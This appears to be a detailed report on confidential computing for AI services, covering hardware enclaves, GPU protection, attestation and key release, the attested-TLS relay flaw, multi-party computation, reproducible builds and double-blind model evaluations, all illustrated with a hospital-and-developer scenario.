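Intel's older technology, SGX, isolates only part of an application. The developer puts selected code and data in an enclave, which even the surrounding operating system cannot read. This keeps the trusted computing base small, but complex development, limited software compatibility and slow performance held back SGX's adoption, according to Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) in *ENCLAVEX*. Confidential virtual machines run existing programs unchanged, but their trusted computing base includes a complete operating system.

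| | Intel SGX | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hardware isolates | Selected parts of an application | A whole virtual machine | A whole virtual machine |
| Trusted parts from the chip maker | Processor and its firmware | Processor, TDX module, the code that loads it, and an enclave that signs attestations | Processor, security processor and their firmware |
| Trusted parts inside the boundary | The enclave's code | Operating system and every program on it | Operating system and every program on it |
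| Shut out | The rest of the application, the operating system and the hypervisor | Hypervisor, host operating system, start-up firmware and the provider's administrators | Hypervisor, start-up firmware, device drivers and other virtual machines |

The difference matters if, say, the hospital's virtual machine runs a log-collecting service with a security flaw. An intruder who took over that service might reach the patient records, because both are inside the boundary. With SGX, the developer could leave the service outside the boundary.

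Management tools can open a similar gap. Many companies run their workloads through Kubernetes, which starts and supervises programs across large groups of machines. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine, with full rights over it. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because software inside the virtual machine carries out the command. Their system therefore releases decryption keys only to the approved application and disables the operating system's functions for copying memory.

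According to NVIDIA's guide to confidential workloads on Kubernetes, cluster administrators should be unable to read the workload's memory or attach their usual debugging tools. This is true only if the software image rejects such commands, so a hospital relying on the claim should check how the developer configured the image.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

Large AI models do most of their calculation on GPUs (graphics processing units), which connect to the main processor through a link called PCIe. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, occupies 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two of NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 GPUs, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. If the protection covered only the main processor, the weights and the patient records would be exposed as soon as they were sent to the GPUs.

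Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include an accelerator (a GPU or similar chip). The first is to build a TEE into the accelerator, so that it receives encrypted data and decrypts it in memory that the host cannot reach. The main processor then either relays ciphertext it cannot read or uses its own TEE to decrypt the data and re-encrypt it for the accelerator. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs rely on the processor's TEE to do this, and need a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor.

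A provider can instead bridge an accelerator that has no TEE to the processor's TEE. The hardware might, for example, let only the processor cores assigned to the TEE communicate with the accelerator. The data cross the link unencrypted, however, so only the access rules protect the hospital's records there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach "is not airtight". The accelerator also needs other safeguards, such as isolated memory and disabled debugging functions.

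When an NVIDIA GPU enters confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host from a protected region of its memory and from most of its control registers. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tested the firewall on an H100. Their program acted as a hostile host and read all 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control space. The share that returned usable values fell from 7.94% with confidential mode off to 0.02%, or 1,042 positions, with it on. NVIDIA does not document what most of these registers do, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the remaining 1,042 are harmless.

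Sources disagree about whether data in GPU memory are encrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, say the data are encrypted. Gu and colleagues say the data must be unencrypted there for the GPU to use them, and that the firewall protects them. NVIDIA's own account supports Gu and colleagues, since it describes the GPU decrypting data on arrival and then processing them. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential AI, and their study measured speed without testing security.

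### The path of one prompt

Suppose the hospital sends a patient record to the developer's model, which runs in a confidential virtual machine with several NVIDIA GPUs. When the machine started, its GPU driver and each GPU agreed on a shared secret and derived separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues' list for the H100 comes to 44 keys. The prompt then travels as follows:

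1. The hospital checks the attestation and encrypts the prompt so that only software inside the virtual machine can decrypt it.
2. The provider's network card places the ciphertext in a shared page. The virtual machine copies it into private memory and decrypts it.
3. The inference program splits the text into tokens. The GPU driver encrypts them and places them in a "bounce buffer", a shared area of memory that the GPU can reach.
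4. The GPU fetches the tokens, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them into its protected memory. The weights arrived earlier by the same route.
5. The GPUs run the model. Each holds part of the weights, so they exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.
6. The output returns through the bounce buffer in encrypted form. The virtual machine decrypts it, then encrypts it again for the hospital.

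*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how encryption protects data in the bounce buffer, which the host can read and change. The cipher combines the key with a counter that increases with every message, so the same text never produces the same ciphertext twice. Each message also carries a tag calculated from its contents and the key. If the host changes a message, the tag no longer matches. The check also fails if the host resends an old message, because the receiver has already moved on to the next counter value.

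This traffic still reveals some information to the host. The contents of commands sent to the GPU were encrypted, but Gu and colleagues found that some other details of the commands were not, and that the time a transfer took could indicate its size.

Hopper GPUs send traffic to each other over NVLink unencrypted, while the newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt it. In Hopper's multi-GPU mode, all eight GPUs in a server belong to a single virtual machine, so no other customer's workload shares the connection. The traffic is still sensitive, because it resembles the intermediate numbers that exposed patient notes in Huang and colleagues' tests.

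On newer hardware, a Blackwell GPU can exchange data with the virtual machine directly over a hardware-encrypted link, without a bounce buffer, if the processor and any switch between it and the GPU support this. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 processors.

All this protects the prompt only if the hospital encrypts it for the TEE. Some services decrypt prompts at the provider's front end and then forward them to the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the provider can then read the prompts, even though the TEE may still protect the weights.

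### What the vendors claim and disclaim

The vendors' central claim is that host software cannot read or alter the protected workload. Intel says customers can exclude the cloud platform's "firmware, software, devices, and operators" from the trusted computing base. In its security review of TDX, Google (2023) likewise wrote that the technology assures customers that Google itself cannot access their virtual machines' private information, even if it has full control of the hypervisor.

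The same vendors limit what they promise. AMD's white paper opens by describing each feature as "a goal that AMD strived to achieve", which the finished products may not meet. The table summarises what each company includes. Side channels are indirect clues, such as timing or patterns of memory use, that let an observer infer secrets.

| Threat | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | NVIDIA's confidential mode |
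|---|---|---|---|
| Host software reads or alters protected memory | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Provider stops the workload | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Side channels | Optional protection against some; attacks through caches and page use not covered | Programmers must guard against cache-timing attacks | Not covered in general, though the GPU disables its performance counters |
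| Physical attacks | Covers analysis of memory chips offline, but not attacks on the memory connection of a running machine | Partial protection of secrecy; none against replay | "Basic" attacks covered in the white paper; physical attack excluded in the deployment guide |

NVIDIA's two documents do not quite agree about physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur give one goal as preventing data leaks through devices inserted into the GPU link or the main memory connection. NVIDIA's guide to confidential virtual machines lists physical attack among the threats its technology does not protect against. Main memory is on the processor's side, where Intel promises secrecy only against someone who sees each piece of ciphertext once, so a customer should rely on the guide's narrower claim.

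Isolation also does not protect against faults in the workload itself. AMD treats the virtual machine as fully trusted and makes it responsible for protecting its own connections. NVIDIA's guide excludes malicious software images supplied by the model owner, vulnerable inference code, and applications that record prompts in their logs. It also excludes a compromised administrator of the system that checks attestations or releases keys. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is "not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system" and that developers must harden their workloads against attacks from the host.

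The survey *Confidential Computing* reports that the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry's association, aims to reduce the ability of a platform's owner, its operator or an intruder to reach the data and code in a TEE, rather than to make access impossible. The consortium considers this aim met when attacking the platform during execution is not "economically or logically viable".

By this standard, the same TEE can be adequate for one asset and inadequate for another. Suppose an attack would cost $5 million to develop and carry out. A thief would lose money using it to steal hospital records worth $2 million to them, but could profit from stealing model weights worth $100 million. If a developer runs those weights on thousands of servers, the attacker needs to succeed on only one of them.

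### The hospital's case with a TEE

The next table repeats the earlier comparison of who can see what, but with the model running in a confidential virtual machine and on GPUs in confidential mode. It assumes that all five premises hold, that the hospital encrypts its prompts for the TEE, and that the weights are unencrypted only inside the TEE.

| Asset | Hospital | Developer, renting machines | Developer, if the cloud company sells inference | Cloud company's administrators |
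|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records in prompts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outputs | Yes | No | No | No |
| Weights and architecture | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hospital records used for training | Yes | No, if training runs in the TEE | No, if training runs in the TEE | No, if training runs in the TEE |
| Size and timing of network traffic | Yes | Yes, for its own service | Only if the cloud company passes them on | Yes |

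The cloud company's entries depend on the hardware, which stops its administrators from reading the records. A developer who writes the inference program could still include a function that sends the records out, so "No" in the developer's column depends on the third premise, that the code leaks nothing. The hospital needs a way to verify that premise. If the cloud company sells inference and writes the program itself, its column depends on the premise too.

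The table also covers only data inside the TEE. If the service stores prompts afterwards, as AWS does with some Claude models, the stored copies need their own protection.

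## Attestation and key release

Isolation does not help the hospital if it sends its records to the wrong machine. An ordinary virtual machine can pass for a TEE over a network, because it can accept the connection, read the record and return a plausible discharge summary. The second premise is therefore that the hospital and the developer use attestation to check the hardware and the code before they release any secret. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust in confidential virtual machines, places attestation at the core of confidential computing.

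### The exchange step by step

The developer has to get the key for the weights into the TEE, and the hospital a patient record, while the cloud company carries every message. The developer first builds the inference program and calculates its expected measurement, a hash that changes if anyone alters a single byte of the program. The steps below follow the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, but add a random number to guard against the reuse of old reports.

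1. The cloud company starts a confidential virtual machine from the developer's software image. The image contains no secrets, and the weights are in ordinary storage in encrypted form.
2. The processor measures the image as it loads.
3. The program inside the TEE generates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it takes the private key, which stays in the TEE.
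4. The developer's key management service sends the program a nonce, a random number for one use only. The program hashes the nonce together with the public key and gives the result to the hardware, which adds it to a report containing the measurement and signs the whole.
5. The service checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, compares the measurement with the expected value, and confirms that the nonce and the public key match the report.
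6. The service encrypts the key for the weights with the TEE's public key and sends it. The host passes the message along but cannot read it. The program then decrypts the weights.
7. The hospital's software makes the same checks with its own nonce, then encrypts the patient record with the TEE's public key.

Without the public key, the report would show that a genuine TEE was running the right program somewhere, but not how to send that TEE a secret. The hardware does not interpret the value it receives in step 4, so its signature shows only that the measured program supplied that value.

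In step 6, the service commonly holds a key that encrypts another key. The developer encrypts the weights, which may be hundreds of gigabytes, with a data key, and encrypts the data key with the service's key, which never leaves the service. The TEE sends the encrypted data key to the service, which decrypts it and sends it back encrypted with the TEE's public key.

WhatsApp uses a version of this exchange whenever a user asks its AI model to summarise messages. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026), the virtual machine generates a new key pair and a new report for every connection, and the user's phone checks the report before sending anything. The phone's check covers the code that compares the GPU's report with reference values from NVIDIA and shuts down the virtual machine if they differ.

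### What the measurement leaves out

A launch measurement covers only the software present at launch. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the problem this caused in the company's own product, which runs containers (packaged programs) inside confidential virtual machines. Containers start after the launch, so all containers on one machine share the same launch measurement, even if they hold different programs. If the key service relied on that measurement alone, the hospital's log-collecting container could obtain the key for the weights as easily as the inference program. The company had to add a separate identity for each workload.

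Settings loaded after the measurement can cause similar problems. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them of high severity, as it recounts in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The virtual machine loaded some configuration files after the hardware had measured it, and a malicious insider at Meta could have used them to run hostile code on it while the phone still received a valid report. The measurement also omitted tables in which the hypervisor describes the machine's devices, and false entries could have given the host access to protected memory.

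Meta now restricts what the configuration files may contain, and its start-up software checks the tables. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partially fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were all low-severity or informational.

### Who controls the key

Even a TEE that works perfectly can't protect the weights if the key management service releases their key to anyone else. The developer can put the service in any of three places.

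| Location of the key service | Who can change the conditions for release | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own service | The developer's administrators and the cloud company | It often has built-in support for attestation | A policy edit gets round the TEE |
| The developer's machine, outside the provider's control | The developer | The cloud company cannot edit the policy | The developer must protect the keys, secure an outside connection and verify reports correctly |
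| Inside the TEE | Whoever decides which code the TEE runs | The key never leaves the TEE | The service is hard to build and may lose the key in a restart |

The cloud provider's key management service is the most convenient choice, but it gives the administrator back the power that the TEE removed. Anyone who can edit the key's policy can have the weights decrypted without touching the TEE, as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example of a hijacked account.

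This arrangement still protects against an administrator who controls only the server that runs the model. The cloud company might also give the two sets of rights to different staff and log every change. But those are administrative controls, and the developer wanted the TEE in order to avoid depending on them.

If the developer runs the key release service on its own machine, the cloud company no longer controls the release policy. The developer's staff can still change the policy, and an error in the code that verifies attestation reports could let an impostor obtain the key.

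A service can generate the key inside the TEE and keep it there. Some confidential virtual machines have no secure permanent storage, so the service may have to run continuously and hold the key in encrypted memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a RAND report on protecting model weights effectively requires this option at its two highest security levels, which cover theft by state-sponsored groups and the most capable nation-states. They also advise developers to log every use of the key and, for the riskiest models, to keep the service offline except when a TEE has to load the weights.

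Confidential AI combines two of these approaches. Its key service runs in its own confidential virtual machine, and the model owner sets the policy.

The same choice arises for a virtual machine's disk. *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (2026), a talk listed by All Systems Go!, proposes keeping the disk's passphrase in a key service that releases it only after verifying the virtual machine. An operator who controls both the host and that service can obtain the passphrase.

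### When a valid report is not enough

Even if the developer keeps the key for the weights safe, a provider that decrypts the hospital's prompts at its front end can read them before they enter the TEE. An ordinary HTTPS connection does not rule this out, because a website's certificate shows only that the hospital has reached the company's site.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to keep a prompt encrypted until it reaches the TEE. The hospital can encrypt it with the public key from the report, as in step 7, or with a key service whose policy lets only the TEE decrypt. With the key service, anyone who can edit the policy can read the prompts.

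Debug mode, which chip makers provide so that programmers can find faults, is another gap because it lets the host inspect a TEE's memory. The signed report records whether debugging is allowed, but separately from the measurement of the code. A verifier that compares only the measurement could therefore release the weights to an approved program whose memory the host can read. The verifier must also reject any report that shows debugging is allowed. This check works only if the report is genuine, and De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used a device attached to the memory to put an Intel TDX virtual machine into debug mode and forge reports.

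Old software can also pass the check. Suppose the developer finds a flaw in version 1 of the inference program and releases version 2. The hardware will still sign version 1's measurement, so if the key policy still lists that measurement, an administrator can start the old program, let it collect the key and then exploit the flaw. The developer has to remove the old measurement from the key policy as well as publish the new program.

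The same applies to the processor's firmware, but the verifier must also get the version number from a reliable source. WhatsApp's client originally read it from the attestation report, and Trail of Bits pointed out that old firmware, once compromised, could put a false number there. AMD's certificates are a better source. The processor derives its signing key from a secret in the chip and the versions of its firmware, so different versions produce different keys, and AMD's certificate for each key lists the corresponding versions. The client now reads the number from the certificate and rejects anything below a minimum.

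Meta also sets expiry dates for its software, and the virtual machine's base image expires within weeks. Every three hours, Meta publishes a signed list of withdrawn software, and each signature is valid for 24 hours. Strict limits like these can interrupt the service. If the hospital raised its minimum firmware version before the cloud company updated its servers, the hospital's software would not connect.

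A report can also be too old. Before the audit, WhatsApp's reports contained neither a timestamp nor a random number (a nonce) from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have kept its report and keys and used them to impersonate the service indefinitely. After the audit, Meta added to the reports a nonce that the phone already sends when it opens a connection.

### Diversion and relay

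The nonce is meant to show that a report is recent. The hospital must also know that the TEE in the report is at the other end of its encrypted connection. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, led two studies of this problem in attested TLS, which combines attestation with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the two computers agree on encryption keys. Many systems send the attestation report during the handshake.

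*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, by Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, deals with diversion, in which a client's connection goes to a machine other than the intended one. That machine may run the same approved software, and its measurement would then be correct, because a measurement identifies the software but not where it runs. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for proving which organisation a machine belongs to, argues that under its assumptions diversion matters only if the other machine is somewhere an attacker can tamper with its hardware.

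*Intra-handshake.fail*, by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, examines relay attacks, in which the client accepts a genuine report from one machine while its encrypted connection ends at another. It tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection, and all failed. Some press coverage, including SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), treated the two problems as one.

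The researchers in the relay study used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for any sequence of messages that breaks a stated property. They modelled TLS 1.3 with a server that attests itself to a client. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that the model began from a version of the protocol already repaired against diversion. Relay is therefore a separate flaw that the repair does not remove. The researchers make no claims about other configurations, such as those in which the client also authenticates itself.

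### The missing property

The two ends of a TLS connection agree on a secret without sending it. Each side picks a private number and sends a public number calculated from it. In a toy version, both sides raise 5 to the power of their private number and keep the remainder after dividing by 23:

- The client picks 6 and sends 5<sup>6</sup> mod 23 = 8.
- The server picks 15 and sends 5<sup>15</sup> mod 23 = 19.
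- The client calculates 19<sup>6</sup> mod 23, the server calculates 8<sup>15</sup> mod 23, and both get 2.

If the numbers were of realistic size, an eavesdropper who saw the public values, 8 and 19, could not feasibly work out the shared secret, 2. If the client connected to a different server whose private number was 3, their shared secret would be 6. TLS uses the shared secret to derive keys for the rest of the handshake, and later the keys that encrypt application data such as a patient record.

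Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, states the property that a secure binding needs. For any report r and any keys k and k′,

if the client accepts r on a connection with key k, and the server issued r for a connection with key k′, then k = k′.

The client and the TEE that issued the report must have the same key. Sardar tests whether this holds for the shared secret, the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages, and the key that encrypts its application data. The hospital needs it to hold for the application data key, which implies that it holds for the other two.

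The seven bindings used the following ingredients, alone or in combination.

| Value in the report | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A random number from the client | The report answers this request | Who holds the connection's keys |
| A value derived from the client's opening message | The report belongs to this attempt to connect | What the server contributed to the keys |
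| The server's public key | The TEE vouched for this key | Whether the private key has stayed in the TEE |

None of these values depends on the shared secret, and neither does any combination of them. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina report that none of the systems they analysed achieved the property even at its weakest level.

Part of the reason is that the TEE produces its report before the key for application data exists, as Van Lare (2026) explains in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*. Sardar attributes the problem to these designs binding the report to a server that the client has not yet authenticated.

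### How serious the flaw is

The flaw is CVE-2026-33697 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The entry, reproduced in CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI. According to the entry, an attacker needs the temporary private key that the TEE uses for the connection to exploit the flaw.

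Miladinovic and colleagues, who work on Cocos AI, accept the finding but say their protocol is secure if the key never leaves the TEE. On that view, the first premise still protects the hospital, but the hospital has no second line of defence if isolation fails. They concede that researchers have extracted secrets from TEEs before, and that a system should not depend on one assumption.

Sardar and colleagues reply that an attacker can learn a key without reading the TEE's memory. Software inside the virtual machine normally generates the key, and poor random numbers could make it predictable. They cite a fault that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while signalling success. They do not claim that this fault broke any attested TLS system.

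They also conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing, because its flaw has a higher severity score than several hardware attacks. The comparison is not very informative, because two physical attacks on their list have no score. The condition about the private key also makes the flaw harder to exploit than the headline "broken" suggests.

### Replies from vendors and the IETF

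The researchers reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025 and announced it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, in January 2026. The table shows what followed.

| System or specification | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw publicly in February 2026 and planned a stronger binding. In August it published two further advisories, both rated critical, on faults in how it checked reports |
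| Proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium | Archived in July |
| Draft specification for attestation in TLS | Withdrawn by its authors in July |
| Privasys | Moved to attestation after the handshake in September |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Published an advisory in July |
| Meta's Private Processing | Still sends the report during the handshake, according to its October white paper |

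In September, Sardar and colleagues still counted Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. Later that month, OffSeq listed a relay flaw in Contrast versions before 1.16.0 (*Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks*, 2026), which implies that version 1.16.0 addresses it.

Meta's case shows the limits of an ordinary audit. Trail of Bits asked for the nonce but did not report the relay flaw. Meta first chose a nonce that TLS generates for its own use, and Sardar disputes that this nonce makes an attestation report fresh. Trail of Bits did recommend that designers derive the value in the attestation report from the record of the handshake, which would tie the report to the connection.

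Sardar recommends attestation after the handshake, when both sides have all their keys, and knew of no attacks on this approach as of April 2026. The connection would already be open by then, so the hospital's software would have to hold back the patient record until the check passed. Sardar has also proposed a fix within the handshake, but it would achieve the property for the handshake key and not for the application key.

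Van Lare, an engineering executive at the confidential computing company Anjuna, says the flaw is in one way of using attestation, not in the hardware or attestation itself. Anjuna's products verify each TEE before giving it a secret, then use that secret to set up the connection, so a machine without the secret cannot take part. This avoids the timing problem, but the secret still has to reach the right TEE. If it is encrypted with a public key whose private key has leaked, the attacker can decrypt it.

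The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is developing a standard. Its charter requires a binding between the report and the TLS connection, fresh evidence for each connection, and formal analysis alongside the specification. It also forbids changes to existing TLS messages. That may rule out Sardar's repair within the handshake, since Miladinovic and colleagues describe it as modifying one of those messages. In March 2026, Sardar and a colleague asked the group to consider adopting their design for attestation after the handshake. Other participants have proposed attesting both during the handshake and after it. Sardar and colleagues argue that the later attestation may prevent relay but makes the earlier report unnecessary.

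Researchers also disagree about whether the report must depend on the shared secret. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes binding the report to the server's public number for the current connection, 19 in the example. The client compares this number with the one it received, and the system attests only numbers that belong to an active connection inside the virtual machine. Sardar and colleagues maintain that a binding without a shared secret cannot prevent relay. Whether the proposed binding prevents it depends on whether the server's private number, 15 in the example, stays in the TEE. While it does, only the client and the TEE can calculate the shared secret, 2 in the example, but anyone who learns the private number can calculate it too.

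*TEE Anchor* addresses both problems by having the machine prove that it belongs to a particular organisation whose premises the client considers safe from physical attack. The hospital would then know that its record had gone to the cloud company's data centre, not a stranger's. It would still have to trust the cloud company to keep people from tampering with the machine.

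## Joint work by parties who distrust one another

Attestation lets each party verify which program will receive its secrets. That program matters more when several parties combine their secrets, because each needs protection from the others as well as from the provider. Two rival hospitals may want to train a model on their pooled records, or a safety evaluator may want to run a secret test on a developer's secret model. Such parties can split every secret among machines that different organisations control, or send all the secrets to a single TEE whose program everyone has checked.

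### Splitting a secret among machines

Secure multi-party computation takes the first approach, and many of its protocols rely on secret sharing. Suppose the secret is 42 and all arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The secret's owner picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 17, and sends it to server A, then sends 42 − 17 = 25 to server B.

Server A's share, 17, gives no information about the secret, because each of the 101 possible secrets corresponds to exactly one value of server B's share. The secret would be 0 if B held 84, 1 if B held 85, and so on. Server B's share, 25, gives no information either, because it depends on a random number that B never receives.

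The servers can also calculate with shares. When the two hospitals want to add their patient counts of 12 and 30, each hospital splits its own count, and each server adds the two shares it receives.

| | Server A | Server B | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital's count | 60 | 53 | 12 |
| Second hospital's count | 58 | 73 | 30 |
| Total | 17 | 25 | 42 |

The servers add without contacting each other, then publish 17 and 25 so that both hospitals can work out the total.

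A neural network also has to multiply inputs by weights, which takes more work. Suppose the servers hold shares of an input x = 42 and a weight w = 2. In a preparatory step, they obtain shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product ab. They then reveal d = x − a and e = w − b to each other. Neither value gives anything away, because a and b are random and the servers never use them again. The product is

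xw = ab + db + ea + de.

If a = 5 and b = 3, then d = 37 and e = −1, and the right-hand side is 15 + 111 − 5 − 37 = 84, the correct product. Since both servers know d and e, each can calculate its own share of the product. But they must exchange messages to reveal d and e, and a large model involves a vast number of multiplications. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) report that high overhead still limits the use of multi-party computation, especially when it must protect against malicious parties.

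The secrecy depends on the servers not colluding, since anyone who holds both 17 and 25 can add them. With more than two servers, some protocols keep the input secret as long as one server is honest. In Wang and colleagues' protocol, the other servers can recover a cheating server's share and continue. If all but one of the servers cheated, the last server would recover every share, and therefore the input, so the protocol stops instead.

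### One provider for all the machines

If servers A and B are virtual machines at the same cloud company, the secret can leak even if they don't collude, because an administrator with rights over both hosts can read 17 in one server's memory and 25 in the other's.

*Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that such deployments "do not truly provide distributed trust". The paper uses the term for a system that several parties run together and whose guarantees hold even if an attacker takes over some of them. This requires that no single administrator control more than one party's machines.

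According to the paper, parts of the industry consider physically separate servers enough. It cites Sharemind, a platform for multi-party computation, where one administrator may control all the parties, and the blockchain companies Alchemy and Blockdaemon, where one administrator may control the infrastructure. Some academic work assumes separate cloud accounts in the same data centre, such as GigaDORAM (2023), which Ostrovsky himself co-wrote. Liu and colleagues suspect that speed explains the practice, since servers in one data centre can exchange messages much faster than servers in different clouds.

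Parties who all trust one provider could instead use a data clean room, a service that holds their data and runs only the queries they have agreed on. Amazon, Google, Databricks and Snowflake all offer one. For example, two hospitals could each load a table of patients, allow a query that counts the patients they share and forbid any query that lists them. The provider's software enforces these rules, so the provider could read both tables.

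Separate accounts protect against weaker attackers, though not, as Liu and colleagues point out, against an administrator with rights across the whole cloud. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example of a hijacked administrator account, one account controlled both the encrypted weights and the policy for their key. If the developer had split the weights between two accounts with different owners, a thief who hijacked one account would have obtained only random-looking numbers. So would a dishonest employee of one hospital, or an intruder who exploits a flaw in one server's software. Separate accounts do not help against someone who takes over the provider's management system, or against a court order addressed to the provider.

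The usual remedy is to place the servers with different cloud companies. Some designers settle for different regions of one cloud, which leaves the same company in charge of every server. Liu and colleagues propose that rival providers build small data centres next to each other, with separate staff and a direct cable between them. Parties could also put their own servers in a shared building whose owner supplies only power and networking. The owner could still tamper with the hardware, so Liu and colleagues suggest cages that make a server wipe its memory when someone breaks in, but they leave the design of the cages to future research.

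Liu and colleagues argue that two large providers would not collude because it would damage their reputations. This argument is stronger here than for a single provider, because a rogue employee at one company would get only useless shares. It is weaker against a government with authority over both companies, a risk the paper acknowledges for neighbouring data centres.

### One shared TEE

The second approach puts all the secrets in one place. The two hospitals could add their counts by writing a short program that accepts one number from each, returns the sum, erases everything and shuts down. One hospital rents a confidential virtual machine and starts the program. Both check the attestation, then send 12 and 30 over encrypted connections. The hospital that rented the machine can switch it off but cannot read the other's number.

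Apache Teaclave is an open-source platform built on Intel's SGX. Its *Threat Model* describes a case with more parties, in which a small business wants to classify images but has neither a model nor the machines to run one. The business rents the machines from one company and the model from another, and uses a third company's inference software, without any of them having to trust the others.

The table compares the arrangements, leaving aside what the agreed output reveals.

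| Arrangement | What one provider's administrator can read | What a thief with one party's account can read of the others' data |
|---|---|---|
| Data clean room | All the data | Results of permitted queries |
| Multi-party computation with separate accounts at one provider | Every share, and so all the data | One share of each secret |
| Multi-party computation across separate providers | One share of each secret | One share of each secret |
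| Shared TEE | Nothing, given the five premises | Nothing, given the five premises |

The shared TEE depends heavily on the third premise, that the code leaks nothing to any party. Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is harmless. If the hospitals' program also wrote the 30 to a log that the first hospital could read, the attestation report would be just as valid. Every party therefore has to know that the source code does only what they agreed to, and that the program in the TEE was built from that source code.

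### Checking the code

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to open the source code to inspection. The model owner and the provider can own it jointly, so that each can check it for leaks, or they can publish it, so that the data owner can check it too. Under joint ownership, the hospital cannot inspect the code that reads its records, so it has to rely on the other two.

An auditor has to find every route by which data could leave, including network connections, logs, error reports and the output itself. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a remote login service left running inside the TEE, which an administrator could use to change the program after the other parties had checked its measurement. If the program mishandles input, one party could also send a malformed file that takes over the program and exposes the others' secrets.

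Auditors read source code, but the hardware measures the finished program that a compiler produces from it. Two builds of the same source often differ slightly, for instance because the tools insert the current time, and any difference changes the hash. A reproducible build removes these variations so that the same source always gives exactly the same program. The parties can then proceed as follows:

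1. They agree on a version of the source code, the compiler and the libraries.
2. The developer compiles the program, puts it in a container, packages it for the TEE and publishes the result.
3. The hospital and the cloud company repeat all these steps on their own machines.
4. Each compares its result with the published one. If they match, the measurement in the attestation report corresponds to the source code that the parties read.

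Without this comparison, whoever controls the build can cheat the other parties. The developer could publish clean source code but compile a version with an added function that copies patient records. The hospital would check the attestation against a measurement supplied by the developer, and the two would match. If the cloud company controlled the build, it could steal the developer's weights in the same way.

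Not every party has to repeat the build. A small hospital could rely on an auditor, and Trask and colleagues note that only one honest rebuilder is needed to expose a substituted program by publishing a mismatch. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how outside auditors of AI services match public source code to published fingerprints, and those fingerprints to the hardware's signed report.

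A reproducible build does not reveal a fault in tools that all the parties share. If they all download the same compromised compiler, they will all produce the same compromised program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration in which tools for building SGX enclaves arrived over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have altered them. If a build is not reproducible, the parties can use software that compares the finished program with the source code, but this takes more analysis than comparing two hashes.

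### A secret test on a secret model

Safety evaluators often keep their test questions secret, because a developer that has seen them may train on them, even by accident. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the problem to a student who sees the exam questions in advance. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined. Yet an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's ordinary service has to send the developer the questions. The developer could instead hand over its weights, but few will do so.

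A shared TEE can hold both the questions and the weights. But the developer's inference code and the evaluator's scoring code may also contain trade secrets, so neither side wants to show all its code to the other. The procedure in *Double Blind Evals* deals with this as follows:

1. One side rents the TEE, and both check its attestation.
2. If the evaluator needs something to develop against, the developer supplies a mock model that accepts the same kinds of request as the real one.
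3. Both sides upload their secret assets and their code, with the most sensitive parts of the code blacked out for the other side.
4. Software in the TEE checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. Each side reads the rest of the other's code and decides whether to approve it.
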